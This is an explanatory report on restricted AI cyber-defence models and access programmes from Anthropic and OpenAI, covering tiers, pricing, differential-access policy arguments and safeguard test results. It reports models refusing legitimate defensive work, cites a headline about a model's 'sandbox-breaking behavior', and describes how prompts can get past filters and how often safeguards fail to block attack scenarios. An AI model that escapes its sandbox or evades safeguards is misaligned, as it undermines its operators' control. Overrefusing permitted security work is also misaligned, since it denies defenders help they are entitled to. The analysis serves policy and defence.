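# Pricing and access tiers for restricted frontier AI models offered to critical-infrastructure defenders

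## What is being restricted, and what is on offer?

Since early 2026 the American AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI have offered their strongest models for computer-security work first to selected defenders, including large software companies, banks, and operators of power grids and water systems. They sell this access at set prices and give some of it away. These are frontier models, among the most capable in existence at a given time, and they are unusually good at finding software flaws and working out how an attacker could use them. Axios called the approach "selective access" in *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) and observed that it gives AI companies a say in which defenders get the most advanced tools.

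### Flaws, patches and shared code

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, for instance to crash a machine, read private data or take control. An exploit is a working method for doing this, usually a piece of code. Developers remove a vulnerability by issuing a patch, which is a change to the program. Security researchers call a flaw a zero-day if the developers do not know about it and so cannot patch it. A patch protects a system only once somebody has installed it. It also gives attackers a strong hint about where the flaw was, so the period after its release is risky for anybody slow to update.

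Operators of critical infrastructure, the systems whose failure would harm many people, are often slow to install updates. Patching equipment in substations and power plants may require a planned outage, coordination with the vendor and regulatory approval. POWER, a trade magazine for the electricity industry, says it usually takes months or years from the discovery of a flaw to the installation of a patch. Much of the software is decades old, and its designers gave little thought to attackers.

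Very little of this software is unique to the organisation that runs it. Programmers build new products largely from existing components, many of which are open source, meaning that anyone may read and reuse the code for free. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers, is open source. So is FFmpeg, a library that many programs use to encode and decode video. Nikesh Arora, chief executive of the security company Palo Alto Networks, wrote in a company post cited by POWER that the average company relies on thousands of vendors and millions of open-source dependencies. Reuse saves a lot of work, but it also means that a flaw in a popular component affects every product that includes it. Repairs fall to the component's maintainers, the people responsible for an open-source project, who often work unpaid. A single patch from them can help everyone downstream,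 but each vendor still has to add it to its product and each operator has to install it.

Repairs and attacks both start with finding a flaw, which is why people in the field call this a dual-use capability. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a developer preparing a patch or from somebody planning a break-in. A maintainer who receives a bug report wants evidence that the flaw is real, and the best evidence is a small demonstration that triggers it. An attacker would build on the same demonstration, so any filter that stops a model from writing exploits will also stop some honest defensive work.

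### The announcement of April 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available, meaning that any paying customer could use it without individual approval. Under the plan in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), twelve organisations, including Anthropic, and more than 40 others that build or maintain important software would use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source code. The aim was to give defenders a head start before attackers had an equivalent capability.

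Anthropic justified the decision by pointing to the thousands of zero-days the model had found over the preceding weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security that many organisations run on their firewalls. Anyone able to connect to an OpenBSD machine could have used the flaw to crash it remotely. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the problem. The maintainers of both projects have since patched the flaws.

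The OpenBSD flaw is more alarming than the FFmpeg one because it could have brought down corporate networks. In their technical account, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) rate the FFmpeg flaw as less than critical and think an attacker would struggle to build a working exploit from it. Finding it is still evidence of skill, because FFmpeg is one of the most heavily tested programs in the world.

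The search was simple. The researchers placed a program and its source code in an environment cut off from the internet, asked the model in a single paragraph to find a vulnerability, and left it to read the code, guess at possible flaws and run the program to check. Many copies worked at once, each on a different file, starting with the files the model had rated most likely to contain flaws. A final copy then judged whether each reported bug was real and important. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and found the 27-year-old flaw along with several dozen other findings. The run that found that flaw cost under $50, but the researchers point out that nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it.

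Anthropic's larger worry was that the model could exploit the flaws it found. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) names the model's ability to turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack, and to combine those into a complete attack, as a main reason for the limited release. In several hundred attempts, Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model at the time, twice produced working exploits from a set of flaws it had found in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the test with Mythos Preview, they got 181 working exploits. They also report that Anthropic engineers without formal security training asked the model to look for a serious flaw overnight and had a finished exploit by morning.

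Nobody had trained the model specifically to exploit vulnerabilities. The researchers attribute the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and the ability to work alone, and they note that the same improvements made the model better at patching. If patching and exploiting draw on the same ability, it is hard to build a model that can do one but not the other, so a developer's practical options are to limit who may use the model or which requests it will answer.

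The evidence for the total of "thousands" differs from the evidence for the individual finds. More than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched in April, so Anthropic could not describe them. For some, it published cryptographic hashes, which will let outsiders confirm later that the company held a given document when it published the hash. By then, professional reviewers had checked 198 of the model's reports by hand and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. The estimate of the total number of serious flaws applies that agreement rate to reports that no reviewer had yet seen.

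### From a withheld model to blocked requests

In April the restriction covered the whole model, but Anthropic said it hoped to release models of this class widely once its safeguards (the training, classifiers and monitoring that block or detect dangerous use) were strong enough. On 9 June it released two products of this class, Claude Fable 5 for any customer and Claude Mythos 5 only for organisations that already had Mythos Preview. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier the company had considered no existing safeguard sufficient for such a model.

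Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic explained at launch that they differ because classifiers, which are separate AI systems, screen requests to Fable. When a classifier detects a request about cybersecurity, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user is notified. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions in early data, so most customers rarely encounter the restriction, though security teams often do. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) lists exploit generation and penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weak points) among the tasks that the newer Fable 5.2 still blocks.

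Since June, Anthropic has mostly been restricting certain uses of a model that anyone can buy. An organisation that wants those uses needs verified access, in which the developer checks who the user is and what the work is, then removes some of the blocks. OpenAI uses filters to screen requests to its general-purpose model and has also trained the model to refuse some of them. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes one level of access that removes the filters and a higher one that provides a separately trained model with fewer refusals.

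According to Help Net Security, companies on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can also use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, even if Anthropic has not verified them for direct use. Claude Security scans code for vulnerabilities and tracks whether anyone has fixed them. Customers with this product-mediated access get the tool's findings but cannot send arbitrary requests to the model.

### Permission, price, subsidy and help

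An offer to a defender has four parts, and a defender may have any of them without the rest.

Customers get permission through an access tier, which determines which models they may use and which requests the safeguards will block. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) introduced three tiers in October. Plenty of security work needs no permission. According to the help page for Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, customers can review code, patch known issues and sort through security alerts with the ordinary public models. The page also describes the lowest tier as suitable for most operators of critical infrastructure.

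Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives the same price per unit of use for the restricted model and the public one, so price is not how Anthropic limits access. A criminal with money could easily pay that price, and a rural water utility might not be able to.

The subsidies come as usage credits and cash. Credits are prepaid use of the developer's own models, while cash can also be spent elsewhere. In April Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. Credits let a team run more scans, but paying a maintainer for the hours needed to deal with the results takes cash.

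Practical help covers training, engineers and finished tools. When Anthropic (2026) launched its Cyber Mission on 8 October, it promised on-site engineers to organisations that protect the control systems of power grids, water systems and transport networks, and free regular scans to open-source projects. A month earlier, OpenAI had announced a training pilot for public bodies and water systems, run with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which circulates threat intelligence among American state and local agencies. This help may be the most valuable part of what is on offer for organisations with few or no security staff, because access to a powerful model is of little use if nobody has time to check what it finds.

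Announcements tend to group subsidised access, training, technical support and partnerships together. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) gives $1 billion as the total for all four, and a few paragraphs later gives the same figure for subsidised access alone. Readers cannot tell how much of the sum is discounted use of OpenAI's models and how much is people's time.

### Tokens and the bill

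Developers bill for model use by the token, a small piece of text that is often a short word or part of a longer one. Input tokens are the text the model reads. In security work, these are mostly source code, along with instructions and the results of any program the model runs. Output tokens are the text it writes. Each kind has its own price, usually quoted per million tokens, and output has cost five times as much as input for every Mythos model so far.

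Customers pay separate rates for input and output tokens. At the November 2026 rates of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, a run that reads two million tokens and writes 200,000 costs $16 for input and $8 for output, or $24 in total.

Most of the cost of a long task comes from reading, because the model normally receives the whole preceding record again at each step and the customer pays for the same code every time. Developers reduce this cost through caching, which keeps recently processed text ready for reuse at a much lower price. The Decoder listed the June 2026 rates for Mythos 5 as $10 per million input tokens at full price, $12.50 per million to store them for five minutes, and $1 per million for each reuse. At full price, a model that takes 50 steps over 100,000 tokens of code would run up $50 in repeated reading. With caching, the total would be about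 $6 if each step follows quickly on the one before. Two teams with the same tier and list price can therefore get very different amounts of scanning from the same credits, depending on how much they reuse cached text.

### The programmes by date

OpenAI opened Trusted Access for Cyber two months before Anthropic's announcement. It already expected that many models with strong cyber skills would soon be widely available, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run beyond the developer's control. In May it launched Daybreak, which The Next Web's *OpenAI launches Daybreak to take on Anthropic’s Mythos in cyber defence* (2026) presented as a direct challenge to Anthropic. Engadget's *Daybreak is OpenAI's response to Anthropic's Claude Mythos* lists GPT-5.5-Cyber as the restricted model at launch. OpenAI had replaced it with GPT-5.6-Cyber by August, and OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*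 followed in November. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program existed before the version in the table. Until October, it had a single level of access and did not include the Mythos models.

| Date (2026) | Developer | Programme or model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | OpenAI | Trusted Access for Cyber |
| 7 April | Anthropic | Project Glasswing, with Claude Mythos Preview |
| 11 May | OpenAI | Daybreak |
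| 9 June | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 |
| 10 August | OpenAI | Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red |
| 3 September | OpenAI | Daybreak for Frontline Defenders |
| 6 October | Anthropic | Cyber Verification Program, three-tier version |
| 8 October | Anthropic | Critical Infrastructure Defense Program |
| 5 November | OpenAI | GPT‑6 Cyber |
| 9 November | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 |

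## Why give some defenders a dangerous capability before everyone else?

Policy researchers call this practice differential access. It means shaping access to AI systems with strong cyber capabilities so that defenders benefit more than attackers. The term comes from *Asymmetry by Design*, a 2025 paper from a think tank, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). The paper proposed a "rapid response force" of important software and security organisations that would use AI to test and patch their products. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026), by two of the same researchers, points out that Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, which all fitted that description, became partners in Project Glasswing a year later.

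### The case for unequal access

The argument starts from the assumption that no developer can keep a capability from attackers for ever. Attackers may adapt an open-weight model slightly behind the frontier, steal a restricted one or, if they work for a state, build their own. If the developer withholds its model from everybody in the meantime, defenders lose time they could have spent preparing. The IAPS researchers call this an "offensive overhang", in which organisations become steadily more exposed to attackers who have tools the defenders have never had.

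Releasing the model to everyone on the same day would help attackers more than defenders. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt argue in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* that attackers have direct financial and strategic reasons to adopt new tools, and fewer obstacles. A criminal can try out an exploit at once and loses little if it fails. A hospital has to test a patch first, because a faulty one could stop its equipment. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airports around the world. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) explains that attackers can also use any flaw the defender has missed, while the defender has to look for all of them.

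A developer therefore has a reason to give defenders the capability early and to help them use it. Ee and Kraprayoon mainly emphasize the help. "Differential" refers to the gap between attackers and defenders. They think developers have concentrated on keeping attackers out and have done too little to get defenders using the tools.

### Where the idea comes from

In 2019 OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2, a text generator, and justified the delay in terms borrowed from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw usually tell the vendor before the public. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines when that reasoning applies to other fields. The answer depends on whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, whether each side can apply it, whether a fix exists, and how much it costs to spread the fix. The reasoning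 suits software because a patch often removes a flaw completely and can reach users automatically. Master-key locks are a poor fit, since the only complete remedy for a weakness that a researcher described in 2003 was to replace the locking system. Substation software falls somewhere in between, because a patch may exist but be slow to install.

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes how a developer can share a capability without losing control of it. The developer runs the model on its own servers and lets people use it without giving them the model file, which they could copy and the developer could not recall. The developer can then check who is using the model, refuse particular requests and withdraw access later. Anthropic and OpenAI rely on this kind of control for their restricted models.

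*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) supports the case for giving defenders a head start. It models what happens when attackers and defenders both put more effort into finding unknown flaws. At first the attacker benefits, by finding flaws in places the defender has not covered. Beyond a certain level of effort, the defender has covered so much that few gaps remain.

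A simplified example with invented numbers follows the same pattern. Suppose a program contains 100 flaws, the defender patches every flaw it finds, and each side independently has the same probability p of finding any given flaw. The attacker can then expect to find 100 × p × (1 − p) flaws that the defender has missed. That is 9 flaws when p is 10%, 25 when p is 50%, and 9 again when p is 90%. A model that raises both sides from 10% to 50% on the same day therefore makes the defender less safe, even though it helps both equally. If the defender reaches 50% while the attacker is still at 10%, the attacker can expect only 5 usable flaws, and the number is still 5 if the defender reaches 90% by the time the attacker reaches 50%. In this example, a head start lets the defender get past the dangerous middle range before the attacker reaches it.

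### Three approaches and three tiers

The IAPS researchers advise developers to restrict access more tightly as a model's cyber skills grow. They suggest measuring those skills on a scale from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. The scale runs from 0 (no skill) to 6 (the skill of a well-resourced state). A model that scores 2 in one area of security and 5 in another counts as a 5.

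For less capable models, the researchers recommend "promote access", in which the developer releases the model widely and encourages defenders to adopt it, for example through early trials or discounts. For models of medium and higher risk, they recommend "manage access", in which the developer checks users' identities, gives different groups different permissions and monitors what they do. They reserve "deny by default" for the most dangerous systems, such as one that would give a small criminal group the abilities of a state. Even then, they want some defenders to benefit. The model's owner could simulate a state's attack on a company and report the weaknesses, without letting the company operate the model.

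Which defenders should get access first depends on their criticality and maturity. Criticality is an organisation's importance to the digital ecosystem or to essential services. Maturity covers both how well the organisation protects itself and whether it has the staff and systems to use new tools. Security matters because a careless recipient could let an attacker reach the model. Before granting advanced access, a developer should look for reasonable security, a clean record and the ability to oversee how staff use the model.

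Organisations that are both highly critical and highly mature, such as the makers of major operating systems and the large cloud providers, are "keystone defenders". Many energy and water companies are critical but lack maturity. The IAPS researchers give both groups first priority, ahead of independent security researchers and universities, which are mature but less critical. Their sample scheme for managed access has three tiers.

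| Tier | Examples of members | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Makers of operating systems, security vendors, other major software suppliers | The full model with minimal safeguards |
| 2 | Smaller security vendors for critical infrastructure, start-ups, providers of outsourced security, researchers | Reduced safeguards: members can build an exploit to demonstrate a flaw, but cannot get a detailed plan for attacking a chosen target |
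| 3 | Everybody else | The ordinary model, with safeguards against dual-use requests |

The examples for the upper two tiers include firms that sell security to hospitals, power companies and water utilities, but none of those operators themselves. Anthropic's lowest tier is meant to suit most such operators.

### What has to go right

Early access helps only defenders who can use it. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt note that a team has to connect the model to its own systems and routines, which takes expertise and a willingness to experiment. According to CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, the benefit depends on rapid prioritisation and effective repair as well as trusted access.

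The access also has to stay with the people who received it. Spies and criminals will want a restricted model, and they could try to reach it through the developer, its contractors or any of the selected organisations. Stealing a copy of the model could do more damage than stealing an account, because the developer can shut down the account once it notices the theft but cannot switch off the copy.

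The restriction must also delay attackers. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, observes that a state agency can steal a model or turn to a foreign one, while a small organisation outside the programme may have no alternative. If attackers find substitutes faster than the excluded defenders do, the restriction gives attackers an advantage. A restriction can still stop opportunistic criminals who have no other way to get the capability, so Commey does not conclude that developers should always release their models.

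Most people will never belong to one of these programmes, so the case for giving a small group early access also depends on that group's work protecting outsiders. Repairs to shared components can do this if they reach operators before attackers gain a similar capability.

### How long does a head start need to be?

Simple arithmetic shows how much depends on the speed of repair. As an illustration, suppose defenders know about a set of flaws on the first day, fix half of the remaining ones every h months, and have a head start of W months. The share they fix in time is:

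1 − 2^(−W/h)

A six-month head start lets defenders fix 75% of their flaws if they halve the number remaining every three months, and about 29% if halving it takes twelve months. Only the ratio of the head start to the halving time matters, so repairing flaws twice as fast does as much good as doubling the head start. To fix 90% of the flaws, the faster group would need about ten months and the slower group about forty.

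Six months is a plausible figure for W, since Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt put Chinese models three to seven months behind American ones. But the formula overstates how many flaws defenders can fix, because it assumes they know about every flaw at the start. If the model instead finds flaws at a steady rate over the six months, defenders have little time to fix those found late. The faster group then fixes only 46% of all the flaws by the deadline, and the slower group about 15%.

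The formula also treats the attackers' arrival as a fixed date. Commey's model makes it random. Defenders deploy their protection at an average rate μ, attackers obtain a substitute at an average rate λ, and the developer releases the model publicly after a time τ. The probability that a defender is ready before either of those events is:

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

If attackers never find a substitute, λ is zero and this reduces to the simpler formula, with τ as the head start and μ equal to about 0.69/h. If attackers instead find one after six months on average and the developer never releases the model, the faster group has a 58% chance of fixing a given flaw in time, compared with 75% when attackers find one after exactly six months. The chance is lower because defenders lose more when attackers find a substitute early than they gain when attackers find one late.

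Commey gives an example in which defenders take two years on average to deploy and attackers take three months to find a substitute. A one-year head start succeeds about 11% of the time, and an unlimited one succeeds hardly more often. A developer could announce a long period of exclusive access and still protect very few systems.

### When a patch makes things worse

In both formulas, a flaw counts as fixed once the protection is in place. Releasing a patch is an earlier step, and the patch helps attackers locate the flaw. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) cites earlier research showing that attacks on a flaw can increase by several orders of magnitude after public disclosure.

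Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each of 100 systems has a 5% chance per year of a break-in through a flaw that nobody has publicised, so the expected total is 5 break-ins a year. After a patch comes out, the risk falls to zero for systems that install it and rises to 40% for the rest. The expected total then falls only if at least 88 systems install the patch, and those that don't are eight times as likely to suffer a break-in as before.

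The comparison changes when attackers get an equivalent model, because they will then find many of the secret flaws too. If that raises the original risk from 5% to 30%, the patch reduces the total number of break-ins once more than 25 systems have installed it. The argument for finding old flaws now is therefore much stronger if attackers are about to get such a model. If they are years away from one, releasing many patches could harm operators who are slow to install them, for little gain.

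Vendors' records cannot show how often this happens. Mosk, who used such records to study Glasswing, cautions that they do not indicate whether or when users installed the fixes. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt raise the same danger for hospitals and utilities, which need their systems running all day. They add that patching every flaw is often unnecessary, and recommend helping operators choose the urgent ones and find other protection where a patch is impractical. For example, an operator might change a setting or block a network connection until the next planned outage.

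### Should suppliers come first?

The case for giving suppliers the earliest access is that their products are so widely used. According to the IAPS paper, Microsoft's software runs on more than 1.4 billion active devices and Apple has 2.35 billion. The paper also describes how one supplier's failure exposed 18,000 organisations, when attackers slipped malicious code into a routine update from SolarWinds, which makes software for managing computer networks.

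By a simple count of organisations protected per grant of access, suppliers keep their advantage over individual utilities even when customers are slow to install patches. If a supplier repairs a component that 10,000 organisations use and only 30% of them install the patch, one grant has protected 3,000 organisations from that flaw. Giving the same access to a single utility may protect only that utility.

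The count leaves out the 7,000 organisations that did not install the patch, which are likely to include many of the weakest operators. The IAPS researchers give high priority to critical but immature organisations, but they also say that a more capable model typically requires a more mature recipient. Under that rule, the weakest operators would be the last to get the strongest models. The researchers propose reaching them through security vendors and outsourced services, which can run the tools for them.

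Many attacks on infrastructure do not depend on flaws that a supplier can patch. The IAPS paper reviews five well-known cases and traces all of them mainly to systems that were set up insecurely. In 2021, attackers disrupted the Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel pipeline, after getting in through a remote connection that required no second proof of identity. In 2020, attackers reached Israeli water systems through exposed controls with weak login protection. Five chosen cases cannot show how common the problem is, but better code from Microsoft or Apple would not have fixed either of those weaknesses. The paper recommends that operators start with tools that list every device on a network and flag unusual traffic.

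Defenders also differ in how much they need help, which complicates the ranking. The IAPS researchers expect large technology companies to adopt these tools partly on their own initiative, because they have products and reputations to protect. These companies benefit from early access to a restricted model, but a subsidy may only pay for work they would have done anyway. The same money could make a bigger difference to a utility if it also pays for someone to act on the results.

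Ee and Kraprayoon suggest prioritising defenders either by reach, which favours cloud companies and security providers with many customers, or by the consequences of an attack, which favours energy, water, transport and communications. They also suggest considering recovery time, since a well-protected grid might be running again within hours while a damaged water plant could take days. They worry most about "trailing-edge" organisations, such as hospitals and port authorities, that have long underinvested in security. Many of these have escaped attack because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets, but cheap automated attacks could quickly change that.

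### The paper's own caveats

The IAPS researchers present their framework as a starting point. They use a model's skill as a proxy for its danger, which is hard to estimate directly, and they call for much more research into which AI-enabled attacks are realistic. Without that research, a developer cannot easily justify a particular restriction or tell when to lift it. They also want research into how attackers would respond, including whether they would target the chosen defenders.

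Some of the obstacles are practical. Clever prompts can get past the filters and trained refusals that separate one tier from another. Developers need to watch for misuse, but defenders may not want an outside company to see their customers' data or the details of their networks. Checking thousands of applicants takes staff and delays access for legitimate users.

Fairness is another concern. The security community has traditionally valued openness, partly because it lets people without institutional backing find and report flaws. Tiers that favour large companies could shut those people out and widen the gap between rich and poor organisations. They could also give the chosen companies an advantage over their competitors, which raises questions of competition law that the researchers leave to others.

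They also warn against assuming that a problem made worse by AI needs an AI solution. Requiring a second proof of identity at login and writing safer software will remain valuable however capable the models become.

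## What does each access tier permit, and how does an organisation qualify?

The IAPS researchers wanted developers to rank defenders by criticality and maturity, but Anthropic and OpenAI sort applicants mainly by the kind of security work they do. A hospital that investigates network intrusions therefore belongs in a lower tier than a small firm that simulates them for clients, even though far more people depend on the hospital. Anthropic tells infrastructure operators that operating critical infrastructure does not by itself qualify them for its highest tier.

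### Anthropic's three tiers

On 6 October 2026 Anthropic combined Project Glasswing with the Cyber Verification Program, which until then had relaxed safeguards only on Opus and Sonnet models. Every tier now includes Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, and each higher tier relaxes the safeguards further. Mythos 5.1 was the newest Mythos model in the programme at launch, and Anthropic had added 5.2 by early December.

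Defense Access covers the daily work of a security team: investigating incidents, reverse-engineering malicious software, writing rules that detect attacks, and confirming reported flaws. Companies, charities, universities and public bodies can apply for access to protect their own systems, as can individual researchers and open-source maintainers. NexPanama's *Anthropic lanza una ampliación del programa de verificación cibernética*, a Spanish version of the announcement, includes infrastructure operators of any size, such as regional hospitals and municipal utilities. An organisation supplies its legal name, address and registration number, while an individual needs government photo identification and may have to take a live selfie. There is no default limit on the number of users. Anthropic aims to decide within two days, down from a target of seven business days in October.

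Red Team Access also lets members build exploits and offensive tools for red teaming, which means simulating attacks on an organisation to test its defences. Only organisations can apply, and each can enrol up to 75 people. They may attack only systems they have permission to test. These can include ordinary computer systems in critical sectors, but Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* lists deploying ransomware and testing high-risk safety systems among the actions that the safeguards still block.

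Applicants for this tier must show that they already do such work. An in-house team at an infrastructure operator needs its entry in a sector registry, proof of a security programme, and confirmation that someone with authority approves each test beforehand. It also needs evidence of skill, such as certificates in offensive security or a redacted report of an earlier test. A testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a publicly catalogued flaw. Anthropic aims to complete reviews in two weeks, though high demand was slowing them in early December. Applicants who qualify for Defense Access can use it while they wait.

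Specialized Access, the tier with the fewest blocks, is for teams with authority to test systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and the networks that move money between banks. An applicant must describe what it cannot do under Red Team Access, and may enrol no more than 25 people. Anthropic reviews each application with the US government and sets no target time for the review. Existing Glasswing members moved into this tier without needing new approval for the models they were already using.

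Every tier prohibits some activities, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops responding), physical damage and the mass destruction of data. The safeguards can still mistakenly block approved users from doing permitted work.

Anthropic may also refuse honest applicants. In October it listed several grounds for refusal, including a main business outside defence, an identity it could not confirm, and a legal environment that could force the applicant to hand over access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

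Approval covers only work on an organisation's own systems. A security firm that wants to use the model for clients needs separate permission for each service. In a managed service, the firm's staff operate the model and the client receives only finished work, such as a report or a patch. Between October and December, Anthropic also began accepting applications for defensive products that customers use without directing the model or seeing its raw output. As of December, it was not accepting applications for products that let customers write their own prompts.

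### Logins, keys and stored data

Anyone who steals a verified account also gets its relaxed safeguards, so the tiers come with login rules. Multi-factor authentication requires proof of identity in addition to the password. If that proof is a code sent by text message, an attacker can trick the user into typing it into a fake website, then use it on the real one. Phishing-resistant methods, such as a physical security key, prevent this by tying the login to the real site.

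Until 15 December 2026, Defense Access accepts any form of multi-factor authentication and requires organisations to replace their API keys at least every seven days. An API key is a secret string that programs usually use to identify themselves to a model, and anyone who copies it can use the account until the key expires or the owner cancels it. From 15 December, members need phishing-resistant logins and can no longer use static or long-lived keys. Anthropic recommends Workload Identity Federation, in which a program proves its identity through the organisation's own identity system and receives a short-lived credential. Anthropic set the deadline in October and had not moved it by early December.

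Red Team applicants need phishing-resistant logins, company-controlled devices, limits on outgoing network connections, and background checks. Specialized Access adds a single company-wide login system and malware protection on managed devices. For both tiers, Anthropic's application checklist asks organisations to replace API keys every seven days, but its set-up steps require administrators to turn keys off, so applicants would do best to plan to work without them.

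Small administrative errors can also interrupt access. In Anthropic's developer console, every administrator counts towards the 75 or 25 places. An organisation that exceeds its limit loses access in all its workspaces until its count is back within the limit.

Anthropic requires members to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse. The retained requests could describe flaws a member has not yet patched. Organisations that already have an exemption for the Fable or Mythos models can use the programme internally without retention. For others, Anthropic plans Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which would let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control while Anthropic's protections against misuse stay in place. Anthropic expected to introduce this in the autumn, but it was not generally available in early December. Most customers of Amazon's Bedrock cloud service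 are also waiting for it, because Bedrock does not yet support the human review of automated warnings that the programme normally requires.

### How different are the tiers in practice?

Anthropic tested its safeguards with CyScenarioBench, a benchmark that requires a model to plan and carry out multi-stage cyber operations. Claude Opus 5.5 made five attempts at each of ten challenges under each set of safeguards. Help Net Security reports that the safeguards for customers outside the programme blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34.

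Defense Access is therefore much more restrictive than Red Team Access. A Defense customer can investigate an attack but will rarely get the model to carry one out. At the Red Team level, the blocks made no visible difference to these challenges. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports that the model succeeded 68% of the time under Red Team Access and 67.6% with no safeguards, the condition that represents Specialized Access. For attacks of this kind, Anthropic is relying on applicant checks, login rules and monitoring to prevent misuse by Red Team members.

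The figures are less precise than they look. Even if the 50 attempts were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the Red Team success rate would run from about 54% to 79%, and a true blocking rate as high as 6% would be compatible with seeing no blocks. Five attempts at the same challenge are likely to turn out alike, so the effective sample size may be closer to ten. In that case, the blocking rate could be as high as 26%. The four successes under Defense Access could also all have come from one unusually easy challenge.

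Four successes out of 50 may also understate the risk from a stolen Defense account, since a thief can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8% chance of success, the thief would have a 57% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Monitoring might catch the thief first, but the benchmark did not test that. It also did not measure how often the safeguards interrupt legitimate defensive work, which matters most to applicants for this tier. The benchmark used Opus, so the results might differ for Mythos.

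### OpenAI's path to Daybreak Blue and Red

In February 2026, OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber offered individuals automated identity checks so that they would meet fewer obstacles in security work, and gave a few organisations more permissive models. On 14 April, the company added tiers for people willing to prove that they worked in security, according to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). It planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

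Users in the highest tiers received GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that OpenAI had trained to refuse fewer security requests. It could also examine compiled software, the form in which vendors usually deliver programs, without the source code. This helps organisations that depend on products they did not write. OpenAI first offered the model to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers.

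OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a limited preview of the next restricted model, GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, on 7 May, and the full version followed in June. OpenAI reported that it scored 85.6% on the CyberGym security benchmark, slightly above the ordinary GPT‑5.5's 81.8%. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) noted that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across all the frontier models.

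On 10 August OpenAI divided access into two tiers. Daybreak Blue removed the filters around its general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for work such as incident response and malware analysis. Daybreak Red provided GPT-5.6-Cyber for building exploits and testing security. OpenAI tested the models on an internal set of aggressive requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of these with its normal filters and 2.0% under Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%, up from 57.3% for GPT-5.5-Cyber.

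Removing the filters made almost no difference because the model itself still refused. In one example, a user asked for a tool to bypass the protection on a Mac's stored passwords and decrypt Chrome's cookies, which can keep a person logged in to websites. Only GPT-5.6-Cyber offered a method.

The two companies' results are not directly comparable, because OpenAI counted whether a model would fulfil a request and Anthropic counted whether it completed a whole operation. In both, the main barrier is between defensive work and attack. In OpenAI's tests, the restricted model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, was not always more skilled than GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol did better at finding flaws and writing them up, which OpenAI attributes to the Cyber model's shorter reports, and also did better on a difficult exploit-building test at the standard length.

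Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber, launched in November, outperformed the general model GPT-6 Astra on most security tasks, including those that Astra did not refuse. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber's cyber capability as Critical under its Preparedness Framework, the company's scale for dangerous abilities. That is one level above GPT-5.6-Cyber. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that the model completed 95% of the tasks in a test of remote attacks, while Astra under Daybreak Blue refused every one.

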